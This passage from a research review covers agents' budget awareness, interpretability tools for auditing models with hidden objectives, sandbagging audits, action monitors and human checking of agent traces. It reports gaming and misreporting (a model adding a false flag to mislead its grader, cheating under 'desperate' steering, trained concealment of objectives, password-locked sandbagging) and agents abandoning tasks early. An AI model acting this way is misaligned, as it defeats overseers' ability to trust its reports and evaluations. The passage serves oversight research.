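Despite the tenfold difference in budget, the tracker saved only about six searches per question. Without it, the agent used only about 14 of its 100 searches, because it stopped once it had a plausible answer or was stuck. When both agents had a budget of 10, the one with the tracker used its budget better but spent 31% more, mostly because it opened nearly twice as many pages.

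The tracker had a larger effect when Liu and colleagues gave it to a coding agent. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, and mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness in which the model works through a command line. With a limit of 50 calls, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 55.4% of the bugs with the tracker and 36.8% without it, for almost the same number of calls and the same cost. Even if the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 12 to 25 points.

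The agent without the tracker averaged 46 calls out of 50, so the limit probably cut off many of its runs. An agent that knows it has three calls left can submit the fix it has, when it might otherwise use those calls on another test. This would explain why the gain shrank to 7 points when the limit was 70 calls. The tracker also raised the average success of an agent handling simulated customer-service conversations, from 47.8% to 55.5% with a limit of 10 calls and from 59.0% to 63.2% with a limit of 50.

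### A count of tokens that agents ignored

Ramp Labs, the research group of a company that sells spending controls to businesses, tested whether a coding agent would use fewer tokens if it could see how much of its budget it had used. It used the same benchmark and harness as the coding test of Budget Tracker, with GPT-5.4 as the main model and a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. A counter in the prompt gave readings such as "You have used 11,431 of your 50,000 token budget" and included a warning that exceeding the budget would end the run and fail the task.

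No agent referred to the budget in more than 14,000 messages from models of several families. Ramp Labs reports that success rates, average spending and the number of turns didn't change meaningfully either, but gives no figures. Those figures would matter more than the lack of mentions, since a model can act on a number without mentioning it.

The researchers then told the agent that its grade would fall with every token it used, and again saw no change. They also gave it a tool for requesting more budget, which it never called in over 5,000 turns.

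In the final test, the agent had to choose between extending the budget and ending the run when it reached its limit. It chose to extend 97% of the time when extending was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. Because only the wording changed, the difference suggests that the agent wasn't weighing the state of its work very carefully.

However, approving nearly every extension may be the right choice in most cases. The agent was told to finish the task, stopping guaranteed failure, and extra tokens cost the agent nothing. An owner who pays the bill would compare the cost of continuing with the chance of success multiplied by the value of a working fix. If the fix is worth $20 and finishing the run costs 50 cents, continuing makes sense whenever the chance of success exceeds 2.5%.

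### A separate model to approve the spending

Ramp Labs next gave the decision to a second model, the controller. When the coding agent reached its limit, the harness froze it and gave the controller a snapshot of the work: the task, tokens used, files changed, tests run and commands executed. The controller could not see the agent's assessment of its own progress.

A scoring rule replaced the missing price of tokens. Approving earned 1 point if the run went on to succeed and 0 if it failed. Denying earned half a point either way. If the chance of success is $p$, then

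$$\mathbb{E}[\text{approve}] = p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{deny}] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so the controller should approve only when $p$ is above one half. The test used 100 frozen runs, half of which would have succeeded with more budget. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions when the controller saw only the workspace, and when the prompt added a piece of information or advice.

| Controller | Workspace only | "About half succeed" | Task's own probability | Good advice | Bad advice |
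|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56 | 52 | 100 | 98 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 56 | 100 | 84 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 58 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 60 | 100 | 98 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 62 | 100 | 64 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 61 | 100 | 90 | 34 |

Only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than chance when judging from the workspace alone. Always approving or always denying requests would earn an average of 0.5 points per run, and perfect decisions would earn 0.75. Opus 4.7's decisions work out to an average of 0.585, about a third of the possible gain over 0.5. GPT-5.4 earned slightly less than it would have by denying every request.

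The main weakness of the six controllers in *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* was that they couldn't tell promising runs from hopeless ones. The paper's results imply that each controller approved between 53% and 59% of the runs. These rates don't support the paper's explanation that the controllers were too optimistic, or its description of four of them as approving in almost every case.

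When the prompt gave the task's own probability of success, all six controllers made the right decision every time. This shows that the models can compare a number with one half, but not that such a number would be available in practice, since the researchers already knew how each run would end. The base rate of "about half" didn't help because it sits on the threshold and so favors neither action.

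The last two columns show results when controllers received a short recommendation attributed to a colleague. Most followed it whether it was right or wrong, though Opus 4.6 mostly kept to its own judgment. GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 56% to 6% with bad advice. Pilots in the icing experiment similarly did worse with an inaccurate aid than with none.

Ramp Labs concludes that spending control belongs in a system outside the agent. The company sells such systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the experiment supports only part of it. A harness can enforce a limit that an agent ignores, but a separate model looking at the workspace was barely better than chance at deciding when to extend the limit. The researchers didn't run the coding agent itself on the same 100 runs for comparison.

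### A model that stopped too early

When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it found that the model summarized its progress and rushed to finish when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. The model sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even though plenty of room remained, a behavior Cognition called "context anxiety". Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

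Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't stop the behavior, so the developers repeated them at the end. They also found, unexpectedly, that the model behaved normally when they enabled a version with a million-token context window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. Under this setup, the model always appeared to have plenty of room left.

This is a developer's observation, not the result of a controlled trial. Cognition doesn't report how many tasks the model abandoned or describe a comparison in which only the nominal size of the context window changed. The report also covers only one model, the first in which Cognition had seen the behavior, so it doesn't show whether later models behave the same way.

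Some readers have drawn a more dramatic account from a study of the same model's activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then used the model's activations to derive a direction for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm", much as researchers had done for "bread" in the introspection experiments. The directions represent emotion concepts, and the researchers stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

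The evidence on token budgets in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, is a single transcript. Deep into a coding session, the model wrote in its reasoning, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient", and its activations moved towards "desperate" and away from "happy". It then continued with the remaining tasks. The summary captions this example as what happens "when running low on tokens", which sounds more general than one transcript can support.

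When Sofroniew and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards "desperate" during coding tasks that had no honest solution, the share of runs in which it cheated rose from about 5% at the lowest setting to about 70% at the highest. They didn't vary a token count and measure how the quality of the work changed. A low reading may make a model more "desperate" and so lead it to take shortcuts like those Cognition saw, but no experiment has shown this.

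### How well agents predict what they will spend

A running count shows an agent how much of its budget is left. To decide whether to continue, the agent also has to estimate how much more the task will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could make this estimate on a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, SWE-bench bugs and a simulated warehouse business.

The researchers first let each model run without a budget limit and recorded what it did. They then replayed the run up to each turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Replaying a finished run kept the usage from making the estimates separate from the usage on the task.

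On successful SWE-bench runs, the true figure fell within the model's estimated range only 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.5% for Qwen3-235B. Estimates were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and environment. Models that solved more tasks were only slightly better at predicting their success or failure.

The models also detected failure late. After using 60% of the budget in runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time. This figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

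The models in *BAGEN* erred in the opposite direction to Sonnet 4.5. They underestimated the tokens they would still need, which would make an agent carry on too long, whereas Sonnet 4.5 underestimated the tokens it had left, which would make an agent stop too soon. A running count can correct an agent's error about how many tokens are left, but not about how many the task will need, since the models in *BAGEN* made that error while they could see the count.

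Even these weak estimates can save money if the harness acts on them. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant gave the biggest saving, but it also wrongly declared the task impossible most often, on 6.6% of the turns in successful runs.

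A harness could also display its own forecast. In the warehouse simulation, a straight-line projection of past spending often predicted the final cost about as well as the models did, but the models were better at predicting how much storage space they would use.

Any budget display can also only help so much, because agents often fail for other reasons. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their abilities into cheap artifacts that do a task in place of a language model. In 48 of 60 runs, the result was clearly worse than the language model working directly. The paper then reran the runs that had hit the budget limit and let them continue, but 47 of the 60 results were still worse.

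### Why the results differ

Budget Tracker and Ramp's counter are the most useful to compare because both teams used SWE-bench Verified and mini-swe-agent. The most obvious difference is the written guidance. Budget Tracker gave the agent instructions for each budget level, while Ramp's counter showed only the figures and the penalty for exceeding the limit. Earlier evidence also suggests that such guidance helps. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system experiment, notes that combined a fact with an action prevented far more violations than notes that stated only the fact.

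Guidance can improve accuracy even without a count. When an agent proposed an answer early, Liu and colleagues tried telling it that it still had budget and should keep searching. This raised accuracy up to a point, but agents with the tracker kept improving after the others had levelled off. The count and the guidance probably work together, since an agent can't follow an instruction to change tactics at 30% without knowing when 30% of its budget is left. However, Liu and colleagues never tested the count without the guidance, so their gains can't be credited to the display alone.

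Those studies also did not include a sham display. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) sets out a better design for coding agents. All the agents have the same enforced token limit, but some are told the limit, some receive a neutral sentence of the same length, and some receive nothing. This separates the effect of knowing the budget from the effects of enforcing it and of adding text to the prompt. It would not show whether a running count is better than a single announcement.

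The budget's unit may matter as much as the guidance. An agent can decide whether to use one more call, but it can't decide in advance that its next step will use 900 tokens. Models are also poor at judging the size of text they have already seen. An agent can therefore work out much more about what it can still do from "three calls left" than from "38,569 tokens left". Liu and colleagues chose calls partly because they thought it impractical to set an accurate token budget in advance. The two teams also had different aims for their displays. Budget Tracker raised the number of tasks solved within a limit, while Ramp hoped that agents would use less than the limit allowed.

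Rewards for heeding the gauge don't explain why Budget Tracker worked and Ramp's meter didn't. Budget Tracker offered no reward, and Ramp's agents ignored a grade that depended on the tokens they used. That grade was only described in the prompt, though, and Ramp Labs suggests that models ignore the meter because nothing in their training rewards frugality. Training can at least improve the estimates. In *BAGEN*, it raised a small model's accuracy at predicting success or failure on the box-pushing puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. But the model's predicted ranges contained the amount of budget the task still required only 47% of the time, and models trained on one kind of task kept little of the gain on another. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether better estimates changed how the agent used its budget.

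Forcing a decision makes an agent respond to its budget, but the response can depend heavily on the wording, as in Ramp's results of 97% and 79%. Liu and colleagues had more success with BATS, a system that adds planning and checking to the tracker. Whenever the agent proposes an answer, BATS makes it check the answer against each condition in the question. The agent must then consider its remaining budget and decide whether to accept the answer, continue on the same path or start on a new one.

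With Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent, but it cost about $1.10 per question instead of 10 cents. BATS also did better in a fairer comparison, where the plain agent could spend the same amount on repeated attempts and take a majority vote. In a version that stopped at the first answer to pass the check, removing the checking step lowered the score from 18.7% to 15.4%. The BATS agent makes its decision just after examining evidence about whether its answer is right, while Ramp's agent had to decide at whatever point its tokens ran out.

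A mistaken estimate of the limit could explain Cognition's result, but not the other two. Raising the window's nominal size changed the model's behavior without adding usable space, which suggests that the model was responding to its estimate of the window's size. A small test by a blogger shows that such a mistake isn't always harmful. In *Does Claude get desperate when it’s running out of tokens?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on five kinds of short task. When the blogger falsely stated in the prompt that only about 500 tokens remained, the model planned more briefly and still got every task right. When the blogger imposed a real limit of 250 tokens without announcing it, 82% of the answers broke off partway, and only 56% counted as correct.

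This evidence is weak because each of these conditions had ten attempts per task and answers were scored by keyword matching. A model also has less opportunity to abandon its work in a single short answer than in a coding session lasting hours. But the results suggest that telling an agent its limit in advance lets it plan around the limit instead of discovering it only when its answer is cut off.

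## Auditors given tools that read a model's internals

An auditor examines a model, usually before its release, to decide whether it has a hidden objective or fault. Asking the model may not be enough, because a model trained to conceal an objective can deny having it. Auditors can also examine the model's activations, but these, unlike a token count, need interpreting, so developers have built tools that turn them into something an auditor can read.

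### How the readings are made

A probe gives the auditor a score for a property that researchers chose in advance, so it can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions from many activations, without researchers choosing the properties first. It then rewrites each activation as a weighted combination of a few of these directions, which are called features. A person or a language model has to label each feature by looking at the passages where it is most active, for example "chocolate in recipes". The auditor then sees a list of labelled features for each token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the longest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

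Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary English. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one copy of the model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. A second copy sees only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers train the two copies together and score them by

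$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't reward text for being true. In one case the text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. An auditor can catch such an error by checking the prompt, but can't check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. They advise auditors to read for themes and to confirm anything important by another method.

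A better reconstruction score doesn't always make a better tool for auditors, either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked an NLA's results on several auditing tests during training. All the results improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the NLA became worse at revealing the method behind a mathematical answer or the period in which a book was written, though its reconstructions kept improving. Rewarding true claims near the end of training made its text more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the text vague and hedged.

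Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the NLA's text adds anything to the transcript. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a blogger's age group, a book's period or a writer's native language from the NLA's text than from the document. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone, so the NLA's text had less to add. They also cite work in which several tools for reading a model's internals, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

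Compute also limits the use of NLAs, because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) looked for explanations that mentioned a threat such as a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input). On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of the positions in a transcript worked nearly as well as explaining all of them.

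### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game, in which teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired this objective in training. The first stage included fake documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as avoiding telling people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why it did so.

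*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. This isn't clear evidence that the teams could read an objective in the activations, because earlier successes with this model relied crucially on access to its training data, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. When Anthropic later gave the task to AI auditors, the auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the fake documents and failed with one trained on data without them. The tool may have worked largely as a search engine for incriminating text, which might not exist for a real fault.

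Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder on general text only. They gave these tools to an auditing agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to find the root cause of the model's odd behavior. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor noticed chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found text that linked the behavior to known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases but none for the idea that connected them.

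The NLA also helped when the auditor could search all the training data. When the auditor could search only the first-stage data, it often found the fake study almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. Auditors with only the first-stage data did better than auditors with all the data, because the latter searched mainly the data from later training, where they expected the problem to be.

Some choices in the experiment favored the NLA. It began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the fake documents. The researchers also read a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought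 the old rules had undervalued it. Even with these advantages, the auditor without training data failed at least 85% of the time.

### AI auditors and 56 prepared models

An auditing game with one model can't show which tools work in general, and human auditors can't play it again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to address both problems. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing off hard-coded answers to impossible programming problems as complete solutions. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of discreet answers alone or a method that also penalized confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behavior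 and training methods.

The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor did 16 runs with each tool on each model.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Successful runs |
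|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads activations. In each, a helper model writes many different prompts, runs the target on all of them and gives the auditor the results.

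Five of the tools were white-box, meaning they used the model's internals. Two of them steered the model by adding a direction to its activations and showed the auditor its answers with and without the change. The other three were a method that decodes the model's intermediate predictions, a sparse autoencoder, and activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation in plain language. The average effect of the five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

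| How the target learned the behavior | Training against confession | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Milder | +0.9 |
| Documents | Harsher | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Harsher | −3.8 |

Averaged over the four groups, the white-box tools made almost no difference, largely because honesty steering lowered the average. The other four tools raised success by about 3 points on average, mostly on the easiest targets. On the hardest targets, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

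Sheshadri and colleagues call the main problem a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce good evidence when tested by itself and still fail to help the agent given it. One reason is that agents often don't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never called it. Another reason is that a noisy tool can draw the auditor away from methods that work. Honesty steering, for example, made the auditor's decisions worse because models under it often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its effort on these false leads.

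The last reason is that the auditor may see the right evidence but not know what to ask next. For the model that hard-coded its answers, the sparse autoencoder displayed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model was faking solutions.

One exception was a model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. With two of the helper tools, it succeeded in 15. The researchers had refined their tools on this model and 11 others, so the readings may work less well on an unfamiliar one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might close some of the gap.

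### When the model's makers try to fool the auditor

The AuditBench models resist confession, but nobody designed them to defeat a particular tool. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had that job. Two of the team's five models sandbagged, or hid an ability during a test, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to set off false alarms. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers, using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception.

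The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. Clearing every model without examining it would have been correct for three of the five. The probes did point to a sandbagger, and Taylor and colleagues rate them well above the methods that used only the models' outputs. But the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the team had trouble calibrating and validating the scores, which made them hard to trust.

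In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one sandbagger the team had missed. But it also improved some harmless models, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they have detected any. Doing so reduces the need to read a model's internals.

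Auditors do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditor examine five models, three of which Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

### Readings in real audits

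The organizers of an auditing game already know the answer, and no release or training decision depends on the verdict. A developer auditing its own model has to decide whether to release it, whether to change its training, and what to tell the public. Anthropic has published several cases in which its auditors used readings of activations, and in some the readings clearly changed what the auditors did.

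The best-documented case concerns early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on five such transcripts. Its output referred to the language of the eventual answer long before the model began writing it. In one transcript, references to Russian appeared even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language. The NLA's output led them to look for such examples, and they found them. Anthropic's summary cites this as a case where NLAs helped to improve its models, though it doesn't mention a change to the training.

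An NLA reading also shaped a conclusion about honesty. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like deception. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. References to deception appeared only at the answer itself, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to mislead anyone. A separate method for tracing how features affect an output supported the first part of this account, but the part about intent rests on the NLA.

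Readings have also been used to choose which transcripts to examine. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card, or safety report, published with Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts with unusually strong feature activations. It lists episodes of manipulation and security bypass among the results.

The reports also include readings that no decision depended on. The NLA's text suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from an evaluation of destructive coding and on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of transcripts from ordinary use. In the destructive coding evaluation, the model never mentioned this suspicion. This matters because good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. The percentages rose and fell as expected when the researchers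 steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. But they aren't calibrated, and in a blackmail scenario the NLA detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include this check in future audits.

There is less evidence on release decisions. In one training task, Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and then added a flag stating that it had used none. The NLA's text described the flag as a trick to mislead the grader. Anthropic withheld the model from general release, but its system card attributes the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities.

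Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 after a worrying reading of its internals. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used NLAs during the model's training to find cases where it seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. The newsletter *41 days* says such unspoken reasoning occurred in about 5% of training episodes and reports that Anthropic called the tendency "concerning". Anthropic nevertheless kept its overall assessment of alignment risk at "very low", according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but does not claim that the model is unsafe.

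Anthropic may have weighed the reading and judged the risk acceptable, so an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the company ignored it. A developer could show that such readings affect its decisions by announcing in advance which result would delay a release. All these cases come from Anthropic, which both built the tools and trained the models.

### A warning before an agent acts

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), who work at the bank Barclays, propose a monitor for operators supervising an agent, who may have seconds rather than the days an auditor can spend on a model. They trained one probe to predict from an agent's activations whether its next step requires a tool, and another to rate the risk of the coming tool call. A harness could then allow the action, block it or send it to a person for review. They tested the probes on recorded runs and a separate benchmark,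 but no operator saw the readings or used them to make a decision.

The first probe was right about 75% of the time for the model GPT-OSS 20B and 71% for Gemma 3 27B. Its most promising use is to catch omissions, which leave no suspicious action in the log. On recorded runs, GPT-OSS skipped 34% of the tool calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those 343 omissions. However, in the main test the probe also wrongly indicated that a tool was needed on 225 of the 966 steps that needed none. If that rate held on the recorded runs, the probe would give roughly 200 false warnings and about 258 correct ones. An operator would check almost one good step for every real omission caught, which is worthwhile only if checks take little effort.

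The monitor uses features from a sparse autoencoder, although probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the main test data. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because an operator can inspect named features. Some of the names are useful, such as those of the strongest features behind Gemma's risk ratings, which concern passwords and logins. But the top features for predicting whether a tool is needed include "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" and "legal and formal language", and an operator would learn little from these about why a warning appeared.

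The risk probe was 90% accurate for GPT-OSS, but about 89% of the tool calls in the test were low-risk, so a monitor that always answered "low" would be nearly as accurate. The probe did catch 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, with 20 false alarms. However, Tatsat and Shater had assigned the risk levels by keyword, and a harness receives each tool call before running it, so a simple keyword filter in the harness might give the operator much the same warning without reading any activations.

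## People checking an AI agent's recorded steps

Most agent products show their users a record of what the agent did, which is much easier to read than its activations. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues call this record a trace in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). It can include the agent's plan, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the web pages the agent visited. A single line of a trace is easy to understand, but it is hard to find the one wrong step among dozens of sensible ones, or to notice a step that the agent never took.

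Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of how well people check an AI agent's recorded steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about AI agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which several of the researchers had helped to build. It operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. While it works, the user can edit its plan, take over the browser or send it messages.

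### Errors that people missed in the full trace

In the first study, each participant gave the agent three tasks to run at the same time. One was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart. Another was to save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to an alphabetical list. The last was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year.

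Excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time, participants working with the agent got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 runs, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12. In six aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

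This kind of error is hard to see because the trace records each action correctly but omits the alternative. The agent's assumption seems to have depended on the website's layout. It consistently assumed that the user was a resident on the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all prices on one page, and a non-resident on the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box.

The log was wrong in the one failed pizza order. The participant had added two side dishes, and the log recorded three items going into the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it, and would have had to look at the browser to catch the mistake.

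Other participants saw a reason for doubt but carried on. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, which defeated the purpose of the task, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants also complained that the text and screenshots were long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after working on something else. Most of them wanted to leave an agent to work and review the result later, so a trace that is hard to come back to is a serious weakness.

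None of the three studies had a condition in which people saw only the agent's answer, so they can't show whether people would have done worse without a trace. They show that people miss errors when they have a trace, and they compare different ways of presenting it.

### Shorter versions of the trace

The researchers next tried three ways of summarizing a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation view explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification view listed the requirements for a correct answer, rather than events in order, and ticked those the agent had met. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

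Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the summaries, and judged whether the answer was correct. The full trace was always available beside the summary. Each participant judged three answers with each kind of summary, and two of the three were wrong. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

| Summary | When the agent was wrong | When the agent was right | Average time |
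|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

With the flowchart, people accepted or misjudged most of the wrong answers. When explaining why, half of the participants said at least once that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." A flowchart encourages this inference because it shows that the agent went to a sensible site and looked for the right thing, but not whether it misread the page, for example by copying the wrong price.

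Participants found more errors with the specification view, possibly because it made them compare the answer with the question. They also took longest with it, and they consulted the full trace more often than with the other two views because a list of requirements gave them little sense of what had happened. One participant said the context was "very torn apart."

The comparison is weak evidence about which summary is best. Each kind of summary had its own questions, so the flowchart may have had harder ones, and the gap between 39% and 65% is six judgments out of 23. The participants' preferences are no better evidence. They ranked the full trace as the most helpful display for checking an answer, although people using it in the earlier study had missed many errors.

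### A faster check that caught no more errors

For the controlled study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification view and linked it to the trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the corresponding passage and screenshot and highlighted the relevant part. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had met it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The baseline was the ordinary Magentic-UI trace with its screenshots and final summary.

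Twelve new participants used each interface to judge two correct answers and two wrong ones. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. Their accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They identified wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but the sample is so small that this difference could also be due to chance.

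Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report average accuracy, time and participants' self-rated confidence (from 1 to 7) for each combination of answer and judgment. Each interface had 24 correct and 24 wrong answers, so readers can calculate the number of judgments in each group from these averages.

| Agent's answer and participant's judgment | Judgments, ordinary → new | Average confidence, ordinary → new |
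|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the participant rejected it | 13 → 13 | 3.54 → 4.23 |
| Wrong, but the participant accepted it | 11 → 11 | 3.64 → 4.82 |
| Correct, and the participant accepted it | 22 → 24 | 5.05 → 4.71 |
| Correct, but the participant rejected it | 2 → 0 | 1.50 → none |

The new interface didn't help participants catch more errors. They missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The entire difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

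The change in confidence is more worrying than the average suggests. With the ordinary trace, participants who accepted an answer were much surer of it when it was correct (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have caught some of their mistakes. With the new interface, they were about equally sure either way, so they could no longer use their doubt to decide which answers to recheck. In Guo and colleagues' terms for reliance, the display may have increased the loss from trusting the wrong cases while barely changing the overall rate of acceptance. However, these averages rest on 11 missed errors for each interface, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

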